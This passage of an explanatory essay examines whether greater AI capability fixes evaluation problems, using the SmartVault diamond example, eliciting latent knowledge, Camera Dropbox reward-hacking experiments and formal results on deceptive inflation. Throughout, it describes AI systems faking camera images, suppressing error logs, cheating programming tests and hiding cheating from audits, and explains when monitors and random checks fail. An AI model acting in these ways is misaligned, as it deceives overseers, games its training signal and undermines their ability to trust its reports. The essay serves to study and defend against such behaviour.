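# Does greater capability solve evaluation problems? The diamond vault and the faked camera

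## Who is fooled when the camera is faked?

An evaluation problem in artificial intelligence arises when whoever judges a system's results cannot tell a good outcome from one that only looks good. Developers train many AI systems by scoring what they do, so a mistaken score reinforces the wrong behavior. In a well-known example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a camera keeps showing the diamond after it is gone. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that even a superintelligent guard, far more capable than any human, would not solve the problem, because the fault lies in what training rewards.

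In training by reward, a system learns from scores rather than instructions. It acts, at first more or less at random, and an overseer, meaning the person or process that judges the results, scores each attempt. An automatic procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers to make behaviour that came before a high score more likely and behaviour that came before a low score less likely. The score is the training signal, and anything the developers intended but left out of it doesn't affect the adjustment. After enough attempts, this procedure can produce great capability, which is skill at predicting the world and bringing about results in it. A system is aligned if it pursues the results its developers intend. Alignment is separate from capability, because a system can be very good at getting results that nobody intended.

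### The SmartVault

The diamond story comes from a December 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future AI systems with human interests. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and of devices, such as traps, that can act on an intruder. The vault's owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work all the devices against a sophisticated robbery, so the owner builds an AI to work them.

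The AI's main component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow if the vault carried out those actions. People watch predicted videos and say which ones look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then tries many action sequences until it finds one whose predicted video the second model rates as good, and the vault carries it out. Some sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but others combine so many devices in such odd ways that a person can judge only the resulting video.

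The design is attractive because it lets the owner use plans that no human could have devised. The same feature allows sensor tampering, which means making a camera or other measurement show something other than what is there. Some plans whose forecast shows a diamond on its pedestal keep thieves out, while others swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. The judges return the same verdict in each case because they see the same video.

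For Christiano and colleagues, the diamond stands in for people. They list ways a camera could falsely show safe, happy humans. The recorded data might not come from the camera, or the light detectors might fail. The camera might work perfectly but point at a moving picture. It might film human-shaped automata, or human actors ordered to look happy. Scenes like these look ordinary only because someone has done extra work to make them look that way.

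### The photograph on the lens

In Alexander's July 2022 retelling, the guard gains its skill by playing through millions of simulated break-ins instead of searching through forecast videos. It flails at first, then settles on whatever works. In time it builds traps that its makers did not design and do not understand; a thief reaches the diamond and seems to vanish. By then nobody can follow the guard's methods, so the overseer judges each run by the final camera image, pulling the REWARD lever if the diamond is visible and the PUNISHMENT lever if the pedestal is empty.

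Then a simulated thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the front of the lens and leaves with the real one. The overseer sees a diamond and pulls REWARD. Training then reinforces whatever the guard did during that run, including anything that allowed the theft.

Alexander warns against calling this a victory of the thief over the AI guard. The situation would be the same even if the guard could destroy the thief with a thought, because the guard "was always a reward-getting machine", never a machine for stopping thieves. On this account, the photograph only needs to fool the overseer.

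The story contains three different events, and a better guard would help more in some than in others. In the simplest, the thief fakes the image by himself and the guard does nothing, perhaps because it never noticed. A cleverer guard would have caught him that night. But the overseer has marked the robbery as a success, and training uses that mark.

Alternatively, the guard notices and helps the thief, or at least stands aside. Alexander has this case in mind when he writes that helping the thief earns the guard a higher reward than stopping him would. But a guard that stops every thief also earns REWARD every time, so helping earns more only if honest guarding sometimes fails or carries an extra penalty, a premise Alexander leaves unstated. The premise is plausible for a half-trained guard that still loses diamonds, but less plausible for one that could destroy the thief with a thought,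 which would earn the same reward either way. Even then, nothing in the training signal would favour the diamond's safety, which is enough for Alexander's main point but not for his stronger claim that helping earns more. A later ARC article, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, states the condition explicitly, saying that the danger arises if tampering with the sensors is easier than achieving the real goal.

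Even without a thief, the guard might try its devices at random and find a way to alter the image it sends through the camera. A picture of a diamond earns REWARD whether or not there is a diamond, so training reinforces this behavior. The SmartVault example is mostly of this kind, because the vault's own actions can produce the false picture. Greater intelligence helps least in this case, because the guard has no opponent to outwit and its own skill produces the forgery.

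### Planning and trial and error

The two guards arrive at the same trick in different ways. The SmartVault's search can choose tampering without ever having been rewarded for it, because it looks only for a forecast of a diamond on the screen. This assumes a predictor accurate enough to predict the results of tampering, a search wide enough to find such a plan, and judges who see only the forecast.

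Alexander's guard doesn't need the forecast, but a thief or the guard's random use of its own devices must happen to produce a false image during training before the overseer can reward it. The scenario also assumes that the overseer has no other source of information, which is odd for a simulation, where programmers could read the diamond's position straight from the computer's memory. Alexander grants that the obvious things to try first are practical fixes, such as a three-dimensional model of the whole room or a camera secured by an expert, but he asks the reader to treat the vault as a metaphor for settings where people can never be fully sure of their information.

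An older and much smaller model allows both routes. *A toy model of the control problem* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a robot on a grid that earns reward for pushing blocks into a hole. Its designers want only one block in the hole. A second program monitors the hole through a camera and switches the robot off as soon as it detects a block there. If the robot plans its moves but has no information about the camera or the second program, it pushes in one block and is switched off, as intended. If its model of the world includes the second program and it has enough computing power, it can first push a block into the camera's line of sight and then fill the hole unobserved. Armstrong added that a robot with no model of the world could learn the same trick by trial and error.

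*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) turned this idea into an experiment called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the run. Each box in the hole earns 1 point and each step loses 0.01, so an agent that blocks the camera can keep going and score with a second box. The researchers first built an agent by value iteration, a method that uses the complete rules of the grid to work out which action leads to the most reward in the long run. When the calculation covered enough future steps, the agent blocked the camera.

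They also trained a neural network on the task by trial and error. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined their released data and found that under ordinary training the network ended up blocking the camera and scoring twice in 91.5% of cases, and doing the task as intended in 7.7%. No thief was involved. This was reward hacking, scoring well on a test or reward function without doing what it was meant to measure. The designers had set the points so that blocking the camera scored higher, so the percentages don't measure how often real tasks would reward such a trick. They do show that both planning and trial and error find the trick when it earns more points.

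### What the guard knows

Christiano and colleagues hold that the SmartVault's predictor must in some sense know about the tampering in order to forecast the false picture. While the camera works, the footage depends on the room. Light bounces off the diamond into the lens, and the diamond looks the same from frame to frame because its atoms stay where they are. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* calls this the "normal reason" for the image. Once a photograph covers the lens, the footage depends on the photograph. A predictor that tracked the thief leaving with the diamond but missed the photograph would wrongly forecast an empty pedestal. To forecast the image correctly, it has to account for the photograph somewhere in its calculations.

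A single correct forecast does not prove that the predictor accounted for the theft and the tape. A predictor that missed both would also forecast a diamond, because its two mistakes would cancel out. The argument therefore needs a predictor that stays accurate over many action sequences, including some in which a person crosses the room and the covered camera doesn't show it.

Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of knowledge, but they use informal tests. Roughly, an AI knows a fact if some feature of its computation varies reliably with that fact and accounts for part of the AI's success, and if the AI also understands how humans talk about such facts. Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out in this way but the overseer cannot see. The problem of training a model to report it honestly is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. With a solution, the judges could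 ask whether a video shows what is really happening, count on an honest answer, and reject every plan that drew a "no", even if they didn't understand how the tampering worked.

The discussion so far concerns a predictor, but Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that the problem carries over almost word for word to agents that learn by trial and error, so long as training has given the agent some knowledge that helps it score well. That condition may not hold. Armstrong's robot could learn to block a line of sight without a concept of being watched. Similarly, Alexander's guard could learn to leave photographs alone without any internal record of what a photograph does to a camera, and the overseer would still reward the theft.

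ARC later found a possible gap in the argument even for predictors. Its article on distinguishing mechanisms draws an analogy with a test for prime numbers. To test a whole number *n*, one raises a smaller number *a* to the *n*th power and divides the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Every prime passes, and almost every other number soon fails for some choice of *a*. But a few numbers that are not prime, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Someone with only this test could not tell 561 from a prime.

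A predictor might use the same calculation to predict that the camera will show a diamond, whether the diamond is there or someone has tampered with the camera. If no step in that calculation distinguished the two cases, the predictor would forecast the false picture correctly but could not report the tampering, however honest it was.

The Alignment Research Center article calls this situation extremely weird, and its author knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms could not be told apart by any efficient test. (Better tests for primes do exist.) Even so, the author gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The underlying hope is that one could detect when a result looks good for the wrong reasons, and the more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of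 ARC's Research* reports that nobody has yet turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. So "the AI must know" is a strong presumption about a very accurate predictor, but it has not been proved.

### Failures of skill and failures of evaluation

The guard may or may not know that the picture is false, and so may the overseer. That gives four cases.

| | The overseer knows the picture is false | The overseer believes the picture |
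|---|---|---|
| **The AI knows** | The overseer marks the run as a theft, and training discourages the trick. | The overseer rewards a theft that the AI could have reported. More capability does not correct the reward. |
| **The AI does not know** | The AI missed something that the overseer caught. More capability repairs this. | The trick deceives both. More capability can correct the AI's mistake but not the overseer's. |

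Suppose the guard misses the photograph, and the overseer walks into the vault and finds the pedestal bare. The guard lacked the skill to do what it was trained to do, and the overseer scores the run correctly. Further training or a more capable guard fixes the problem, so the reply that a cleverer guard would have caught the thief is right in this case.

The idea that greater capability solves the problem fits much less well once the overseer believes the faked picture. This is a failure of evaluation: the training signal is wrong, and it stays wrong however skilled the guard becomes, because the guard's skill doesn't inform the overseer. The guard could correct the error by telling the overseer about the photograph, and a more capable guard would have more to tell. But training has to give the guard a reason to do so, and an overseer who scores runs by the camera image gives PUNISHMENT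 when the image shows an empty pedestal and REWARD when it shows a photograph of the diamond.

The appeal to intelligence is half right when the trick deceives both the guard and the overseer. Suppose a guard really does pursue the diamond's safety, however it came to do so, and relies on the same camera as the overseer. The photograph fools it. A more capable guard might notice that the pedestal has become lighter, or that the shadows in the picture never move, and stop the thief. Christiano and colleagues allow for such mistakes. A human operator may think up a trick that fools even the AI, and an AI that honestly reports its conclusions will then give a false answer, though greater capability makes honest reports more accurate.

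This solution depends on the guard being aligned, though. With the same extra insight, a guard that pursues whatever earns REWARD learns only that the photograph earns as much as the diamond. We can't rely on training to separate the two kinds of guard, because the overseer gives full marks whether the thief escapes or the guard stops him. Whether reward actually becomes an AI's aim is a separate question.

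Capability can also make matters worse when the overseer starts out well informed. If the overseer punishes the tampering it can spot, the guard may learn to leave the camera alone, or it may learn a kind of tampering the overseer cannot spot. Farquhar and colleagues warn that advanced systems may learn to do the unwanted thing undetected. *Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital's online collection of explanations about AI alignment, gives the general reason. In its example, an agent earns reward when its camera shows an apricot on a plate. The designers assume that the only practical way to produce that image is to put an apricot on the plate. A sufficiently advanced agent has other ways, such as putting a television screen in front of the camera, an example that anticipates Alexander's photograph.

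Camera Dropbox shows both effects of capability in one experiment. Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead the agent planned and the quality of its hints about which moves were useful, but kept the rules for awarding points the same. With poor hints, an agent that planned only a short way ahead lacked the skill to get a box into the hole. When it planned further ahead, it did the task as intended. When it planned further still, it blocked the camera and scored twice.

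## What does training reward when the overseer sees only a camera image?

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of the mistake that the vault's overseer makes. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to adapt models such as ChatGPT. People compare pairs of results and pick the one they prefer, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and training then pushes the AI toward whatever that function scores highly. Earlier analyses assumed that these people could see everything that had happened. The paper works out what training favours when they see only part of it.

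### True return and observed return

A complete run, written *s*, records the state of the vault at every moment, including where the diamond and the thief are and what covers the lens. Each state has a reward, a number for how much the overseer would value that state if fully informed. The true return *G*(*s*) is the sum of these rewards over the run. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and because chance also affects the outcome, one policy can lead to different runs. *J* is a policy's average true return, and the developers want the policy with the highest *J*.

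The overseer sees an observation *O*(*s*), such as the camera footage. Different runs can produce the same footage, as a safe diamond and a taped photograph do. So the overseer has to guess, and the belief *B*(*s′* | *o*) is the probability the overseer gives to run *s′* after seeing footage *o*. The belief need not be a sensible one. The observed return, written *G*ₒ, is how good a run looks to someone with that belief:

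*G*ₒ(*s*) = the sum, over all runs *s′*, of *B*(*s′* | *O*(*s*)) × *G*(*s′*)

Suppose a run is worth 1 if the diamond is safe at the end and 0 if it is gone, and an overseer who sees a diamond on the screen is 95% confident that it is there. Every run that ends with a picture of the diamond then has an observed return of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. A theft hidden by a faked camera image also gets 0.95, although its true return is 0.

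The next ingredient is how people choose. Lang and colleagues use a standard assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, that people usually pick the better of two runs but sometimes slip, and slip more often when the two are close. An overseer who saw everything would prefer run *s* to run *s′* with probability

*P* = σ(β × [*G*(*s*) − *G*(*s′*)]),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability and β measures how reliable the chooser is. An overseer who sees only footage compares observed returns instead, so *G*ₒ takes the place of *G* in the formula.

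The program that fits the reward function does not account for the overseer seeing only a camera image. It uses the first formula to search for a return function, *G̃*, that would explain the choices.

1. The function σ is reversible, so the program can work back from choice probabilities to a difference in returns: *G̃*(*s*) − *G̃*(*s′*) = (1/β) × log[*P*/(1 − *P*)].
2. The overseer's choices came from observed returns, so the right-hand side equals *G*ₒ(*s*) − *G*ₒ(*s′*).
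3. Keep *s′* fixed as a reference and let *s* vary. Then *G̃*(*s*) equals *G*ₒ(*s*) plus a constant.

With β = 1, for instance, the overseer picks footage of a diamond over footage of a bare pedestal 72.1% of the time. The logarithm of 0.721/0.279 is 0.95, so the program assigns runs that show a diamond on camera, including the theft, a value 0.95 higher than runs that show a bare pedestal.

Adding a constant to every run's return doesn't change which policy has the highest average. Given unlimited comparisons, then, training favours the policy with the highest average observed return, *J*ₒ. This result, Proposition 4.1 in the paper, requires that a given run always produce the same footage. If the footage were partly random, *P* would be an average over possible footage, and the second step would fail because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Lang and colleagues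 extend the result to direct preference optimization, a popular variant that trains on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. No derivation is needed for Alexander's overseer, whose lever pulls already depend on how each run looked.

These steps don't depend on how capable the AI is. A more capable AI comes closer to the highest possible *J*ₒ, and whether that is good depends on how closely *J*ₒ and *J* agree.

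### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A run can look better or worse than it is. Its overestimation error, *E*⁺, is *G*ₒ − *G* when that difference is positive, and zero otherwise. Its underestimation error, *E*⁻, is *G* − *G*ₒ when that difference is positive, and zero otherwise. A policy's two errors are the averages of these errors over the runs it produces.

Lang and colleagues define two ways for a policy to go wrong compared with a reference policy, normally the truly best one. One is deceptive inflation, in which the policy has both a higher *J*ₒ and a higher average overestimation error than the reference. This means that it looks better and that people overestimate it more. A policy that reliably causes false beliefs because training rewards them counts as deceptive even if the AI has no intention to deceive and no notion of a belief.

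A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but also a lower true return *J*. It reduces the overseer's doubt about its work, but does worse work overall as a result. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving to an adviser that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

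The paper's Theorem 4.5 connects the two definitions to training. It applies when each state always produces the same observation. If a policy maximizes observed return but not true return, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that maximizes true return but not observed return.

The proof is short. For any run, *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ = *G*ₒ − *G*, because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaged over a policy's runs, this becomes

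average *E*⁺ − average *E*⁻ = *J*ₒ − *J*.

The best-looking policy has a higher *J*ₒ and a lower *J* than the truly best policy, so the right-hand side is larger, and the left-hand side must be larger too. This means that either the average overestimation error is higher or the average underestimation error is lower. The first, combined with the higher *J*ₒ, is deceptive inflation, and the second, combined with the lower *J*, is overjustification.

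The theorem rules out the possibility that a policy could look best to the overseer and fall short on true return while leaving the overseer's errors unchanged. It doesn't establish how much true return is lost, or that a real training run will reach the best-looking policy.

### A hidden error message

The paper's main example is an AI assistant that installs software while the overseer reads a log. The assistant first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for computation. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, exactly as if the assistant had stopped after the drivers. Hiding a failure subtracts a further 1 in this example, because the overseer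 would dislike it.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and an overseer who sees no mention of CUDA in the log thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, so the observed return for that log is their average, −2. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4.

| Policy | Average true return | Average observed return |
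|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The honest attempt is best, but the attempt that hides errors looks best because an empty log looks less bad (−2) than one with an error (−4). This second attempt is an example of deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5, compared with 0 for the honest attempt.

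A more suspicious overseer could prevent this. With these rewards, training no longer rewards the assistant more for hiding errors once the overseer thinks the chance of a hidden failure is more than five in six. But too much suspicion can lead to overjustification, where the assistant takes a worse action to prove that it isn't hiding anything. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only a tenth of the time, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, and the overseer is 90% sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure. Stopping is still worth 1, but the overseer now values it at −4.4. An honest attempt at the installation is worth −2.5, and the overseer values it at −2.5 too, so training favors the attempt even though it will probably fail.

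Lang and colleagues checked the algebra by experiment. A program simulated the overseer by choosing between runs according to the formula above. They fitted rewards to its choices over all 28 pairs of possible runs, computed the best policy for those rewards, and repeated the procedure ten times for each setting. Every time, the learned policy hid errors in the first case and made the doomed attempt in the second. When they varied the penalty and the overseer's suspicion, the policy switched from hiding to logging exactly where the formula predicted.

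In a second task, the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no trace in the log unless the assistant asks for a long report, which the overseer would rather not read. When the overseer was 90% confident that no message meant success, training taught the assistant to skip NumPy. That policy shows both failures, because people overestimate it by 4.5 on average and it also removes a small underestimation of the honest policy. When the overseer was only 10% confident, training taught the assistant to produce the unwanted report. Here theory and experiment disagreed in four of the settings tried. The experiment used a simulated overseer and a handful of states, so it gives evidence about whether the reasoning is correct but doesn't show how often real training goes this way.

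### The vault in numbers

A similar calculation for the vault, using illustrative numbers, shows how capability matters. The AI earns a reward of 0.95 if the screen shows a diamond and 0 if it shows an empty pedestal. It can either guard the diamond or try to fake the picture, but trying to fake it loses the diamond whether or not the fake works. A weak AI succeeds 60% of the time when it guards and 10% of the time when it fakes. For a strong AI, those rates are 98% and 99.9%.

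| Policy | Average observed return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AI guards | 0.570 | 0.60 |
| Weak AI fakes | 0.095 | 0 |
| Strong AI guards | 0.931 | 0.98 |
| Strong AI fakes | 0.949 | 0 |

Training the weak AI produces a poor guard, which scores 0.57 and delivers a true value of 0.60. The same scoring rule turns the strong AI into a faker, because faking scores 0.949 and guarding scores only 0.931. The true value is then zero, though the strong AI could have delivered 0.98 by guarding. Anyone who followed the scores would see them rise from 0.57 to 0.949 and conclude that the vault had become safer.

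The strong AI became better at both tasks, but it switched to faking because its skill at faking overtook its skill at guarding. This meets the Alignment Research Center's condition that tampering be easier than the real goal. If the strong AI had guarded perfectly, guarding would have earned 0.95 and faking 0.949, so training would have slightly favoured guarding. Greater capability therefore doesn't always make things worse here, because the outcome depends on which skill grows faster. The overseer can't tell which one has from the scores.

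Suspicion doesn't help the overseer here, because the two policies produce identical images when they succeed. If the overseer trusted the image half as much, both scores would halve and faking would still score higher. Suspicion helped in the software example because an honest failure and a hidden one left different logs, so the overseer could give the silent log a lower score than the honest one.

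No other way of scoring the two images would help either. If a diamond on the screen scores higher than an empty pedestal, training selects the policy that shows a diamond most reliably, which is to fake the image. If the empty pedestal scores higher, the AI does best by leaving the door open. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which the best action looks the same as a worse one but produces that appearance slightly less reliably. They show that no pattern of preferences the overseer could choose would make training select the best action.

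An overseer who sometimes inspects the vault can make guarding the diamond score higher than faking the camera image. Suppose the overseer inspects the vault after a random fraction *q* of runs, scoring 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't, and scores the remaining runs by the camera as before. Guarding then earns 0.98 × [0.95 × (1 − *q*) + *q*], which is 0.931 + 0.049*q*, and faking earns 0.949 × (1 − *q*). Guarding scores higher once *q* exceeds about 1.8%. At 2%, guarding earns 0.932 and faking earns 0.930.

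The required inspection rate is this low only because the strong AI is nearly as good at guarding the diamond as at faking the camera image. If it guarded successfully 90% of the time, the overseer would have to inspect about 9.5% of runs, and if it succeeded only 60% of the time, the rate would rise to about 39%.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition in terms of evaluation error, *J*ₒ − *J*. An inferior policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the difference in their true returns. In the vault, faking has an evaluation error of +0.949 and guarding has one of −0.049. The difference is 0.998, slightly more than the 0.98 that faking loses in true return.

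The paper then adds a monitor, which reads everything the AI did and tries to expose deception, and a verifier, which checks the monitor's accusations and penalizes the AI for the sound ones. If the verifier makes no mistakes, and the expected penalty for every deceptive policy exceeds what that policy gains from evaluation error, then no equilibrium involves deception. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies in which the monitor accuses as well as it can in every case and the AI responds as well as it can to the monitor. The guarantee still holds if the verifier makes small errors, provided the penalties meet a stricter condition. The condition on penalties is sufficient but stronger than the vault example needs, since a penalty of 0.02 would already bring the deceptive policy's 0.949 below the honest policy's 0.931. The verifier is the harder requirement, because it has to know what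 really happened.

Experiments with language models suggest that even frequent random checks can fail to deter cheating. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on programming problems, using a simple test that the model could cheat by supplying its own test function. An answer that passed earned 3.5, an ordinary failure earned 0.5, and a cheat caught by a stricter check earned −2.5. When a random third of the passing answers were checked, cheats still made up between 46% and 56% of answers late in training, about the same as the 53% without checks.

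The rewards may explain this. A cheat with a one-in-three chance of being checked earns about 1.5 on average, three times as much as an honest failure. Cheating therefore still earned more than honest work on any problem that the model could solve honestly less than about a third of the time, much as faking does in a vault that is hard to guard. Cheating fell to near zero within about ten training steps when the researchers kept the same penalty and checked the same share of answers, but started with the problems on which the fewest of the model's 16 attempts had passed. On those problems, a pass was more likely to be a cheat, and training reinforced an unchecked cheat most strongly.

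All of this assumes that the AI cannot fake the inspection. If it can, the inspection has the same weakness as the camera. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) uses a simple model to show that penalties for detected cheating then favour concealed cheating whenever the penalties avoided outweigh the drawbacks of hiding.

### An overseer who knows the policy

Lang and colleagues also prove an exception. If the overseer knows exactly which policy the AI follows and reasons perfectly about how the environment works, the policy's average observed return equals its average true return. Such an overseer could score the AI without a camera, giving 0 to a policy that always fakes the image and 0.98 to one that always guards the diamond and succeeds 98% of the time.

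The same result holds for the camera. A perfect reasoner who is told that the AI always fakes the image gives no weight to a diamond on the screen, but takes the same image as certain proof if told that the AI always guards the diamond. The error in the table above arose because the overseer stayed 95% confident in both cases, even though the policy behind the image had changed. More generally, a perfect reasoner who knows the policy will overrate some runs and underrate others, but these errors cancel out over the runs the policy actually produces.

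The errors in reward cancel only on average. Suppose an AI guards the diamond on half the nights and fakes the camera image on the other half, and the overseer knows this. A diamond on the screen is then real about 49.5% of the time, so each diamond image gets a reward of 0.495. The policy's average reward is 0.49, which is correct. But faked images get the same reward as real ones, and faking produces an image slightly more reliably, so training that assigns credit night by night would still nudge the AI toward faking. To benefit from this correct average, the overseer would have to compare entire policies, scoring each with full knowledge of what it does.

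Lang and colleagues call the assumptions of this result unrealistic, as a vault whose plans nobody can follow illustrates. The exception matters because it shows that the problem lies in what the overseer knows. With the same camera and the same AI, the gap between observed and true return closes when the overseer knows enough. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on feedback given in hindsight, extends the argument from what people cannot see to what they cannot predict, such as how well an AI's advice will turn out.

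### Correcting for the overseer's beliefs

Even when the overseer doesn't know the policy, developers might know how the overseer thinks. The program that fits the reward function could then use the correct formula, which includes the overseer's beliefs, and attribute each choice to what the overseer believed had happened. Lang and colleagues ask how much the overseer's choices would reveal in that case.

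From the overseer's choices, the program can infer the average return of the runs the overseer has in mind for each observation, but not always the return of each run separately. In the vault, it learns that 0.95 × (value of a safe diamond) + 0.05 × (value of a faked picture) = 0.95. The intended solution is 1 for the safe diamond and 0 for the fake, but 0 for the safe diamond and 19 for the fake also fits. An AI trained on the second solution would fake pictures, even though the program had modelled the overseer perfectly.

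Theorem 5.2 gives the conditions under which this can happen. The choices determine the true return function up to a constant and what the paper calls the ambiguity. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the returns that average to zero under the overseer's beliefs for every observation and that could arise from assigning rewards to individual states. (Formally, it is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** averages returns over beliefs and **Γ** adds up the rewards of states.) If the only such change is zero, unlimited feedback is enough to determine what the overseer values.

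The second condition can resolve the ambiguity in the vault example. Suppose the program is allowed to assume that a missing diamond has the same value whatever the camera shows. The overseer gives 0 to a visibly empty pedestal, so a faked picture must also be worth 0, and the safe diamond must be worth 1. The NumPy example is similar. Unambiguous logs fix the value of stopping after Python, and the value of a silent success then follows from the average. In the CUDA example, no other log distinguishes a success with error messages switched on from one with them suppressed, so the ambiguity remains.

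Lang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a program that knew the overseer's beliefs. This corrected version found the truly best policy in three of four settings where ordinary training had gone wrong. In the fourth, a CUDA task with an even chance of success, it still hid errors. One of the three successes was also in a CUDA setting where some ambiguity remained, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

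Nobody will know an overseer's beliefs exactly. But by Theorem 5.4, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs leads to a correspondingly small error in the inferred returns where the ambiguity vanishes. If the vault's developers assumed the overseer was 90% confident in the picture when the real figure was 95%, they would value a safe diamond at 1.06 rather than 1, and the AI would still guard it.

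A greater difficulty is that people don't hold probabilities over complete histories of a vault or a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces those histories with features, the higher-level properties a person cares about, such as whether the diamond is there. The overseer's belief becomes a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present. The ambiguity disappears if the beliefs that different observations produce span, in the linear algebra sense, all the combinations of features that can really occur. If the only feature is "diamond present", one image is enough, as long as it gives the overseer some degree of belief that the diamond is there.

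Developers would not have to know the true list of features either. Lang and Forré show that a different model of the overseer is enough if it can represent everything the true model can, a property they call covering, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

To reward a run for keeping the diamond safe, the training procedure has to establish whether the diamond was safe in that run. Even a perfect account of what the overseer values doesn't provide that information. The program in the experiments by Lang and colleagues had access to the true states, but the vault's owner sees only a camera image, and the AI may be the only party with more information.

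### When the reward model is nearly right

Proposition 4.1 assumes unlimited comparisons. Developers have a limited number, and they check the fitted reward function, or reward model, by measuring its average error on examples it hasn't seen. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently small expected error guarantees low regret, which is the shortfall in true return compared with the best policy. But for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic distributions of test data under which a reward model can have that error and still lead to a policy with large regret.

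The two results are compatible because what counts as "sufficiently small" depends on the data. Suppose that one test run in a thousand contains a faked picture, and that the reward model scores every run correctly except the fakes, to which it gives 1 instead of 0. Its average error is 0.001. Training an AI on this model rewards faking, and once the AI fakes the picture every night, the model is wrong on nearly every night. Training has changed which runs occur, and Fluri and colleagues identify this kind of shift as the main source of the mismatch. They find similar problems with regularisation, a common precaution that penalises the AI for straying far from its initial behaviour.

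In this last example, the reward model could have learned the wrong scores for the few cases that matter even if the overseer was never fooled and the test runs were all labeled correctly.

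## Can correct feedback teach a capable AI to report what it knows?

An honest answer from the AI would give the overseer the information that the camera leaves out, so Christiano and colleagues propose a second round of training that teaches the AI to answer questions. They picture the SmartVault's predictor as working in two stages, first working out what is happening in the room and then turning the result into a predicted video. The proposal adds another output to the same network, called the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from whatever the first stage has worked out. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay compares this with a chess program that has two outputs, one rewarded when Black wins and one when White wins, both drawing on the same knowledge of chess. Similarly, the reporter can be rewarded for true answers while the rest of the system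 is rewarded for a picture of a diamond.

People can't give reliable answers about break-ins they can't follow, so the reporter learns from easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, and people can tell exactly what happened from the video and the list of actions. This AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. People label each run, and training rewards the reporter for matching the labels. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained this way would also answer hard questions honestly, because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

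### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues look for ways the plan could fail by supposing that the predictor and the people who label the runs each store their knowledge in a Bayes net. This is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first. The two nets have different variables. The predictor might record what occupies every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond's location as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country".

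One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond's coordinates in the predictor, checks which human category they fall into, and answers with that category. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| Run | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Safe" | "Safe" | "Safe" |
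| A thief covers the lens with a photograph, which visibly slips | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A strong AI fakes the picture perfectly | None | "Gone" | "Safe" |

Training uses only runs like the first two, so both reporters get perfect scores. On the third, the human simulator makes the same mistake as the overseer. An overseer who relied on the simulator to reject bad plans would reject only those that already looked bad, so the search could still choose tampering.

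Mislabelled runs make the problem worse, because if a person marks a stolen diamond as safe, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and outscores the direct translator. Alexander concludes that an AI trained on such examples "will definitely learn" to convince people that the diamond is safe. His claim is too strong for a single accidental error, which no reporter could have predicted, but it is close to right for mistakes that follow a pattern.

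### Labels from the person who staged the theft

One fix is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the run herself. If she takes the diamond and tapes a photograph over the lens, she labels the diamond "gone", even if the photograph fools the observers. A reporter that imitates the observers is then marked wrong, while the direct translator is marked right whenever the predictor has noticed the trick.

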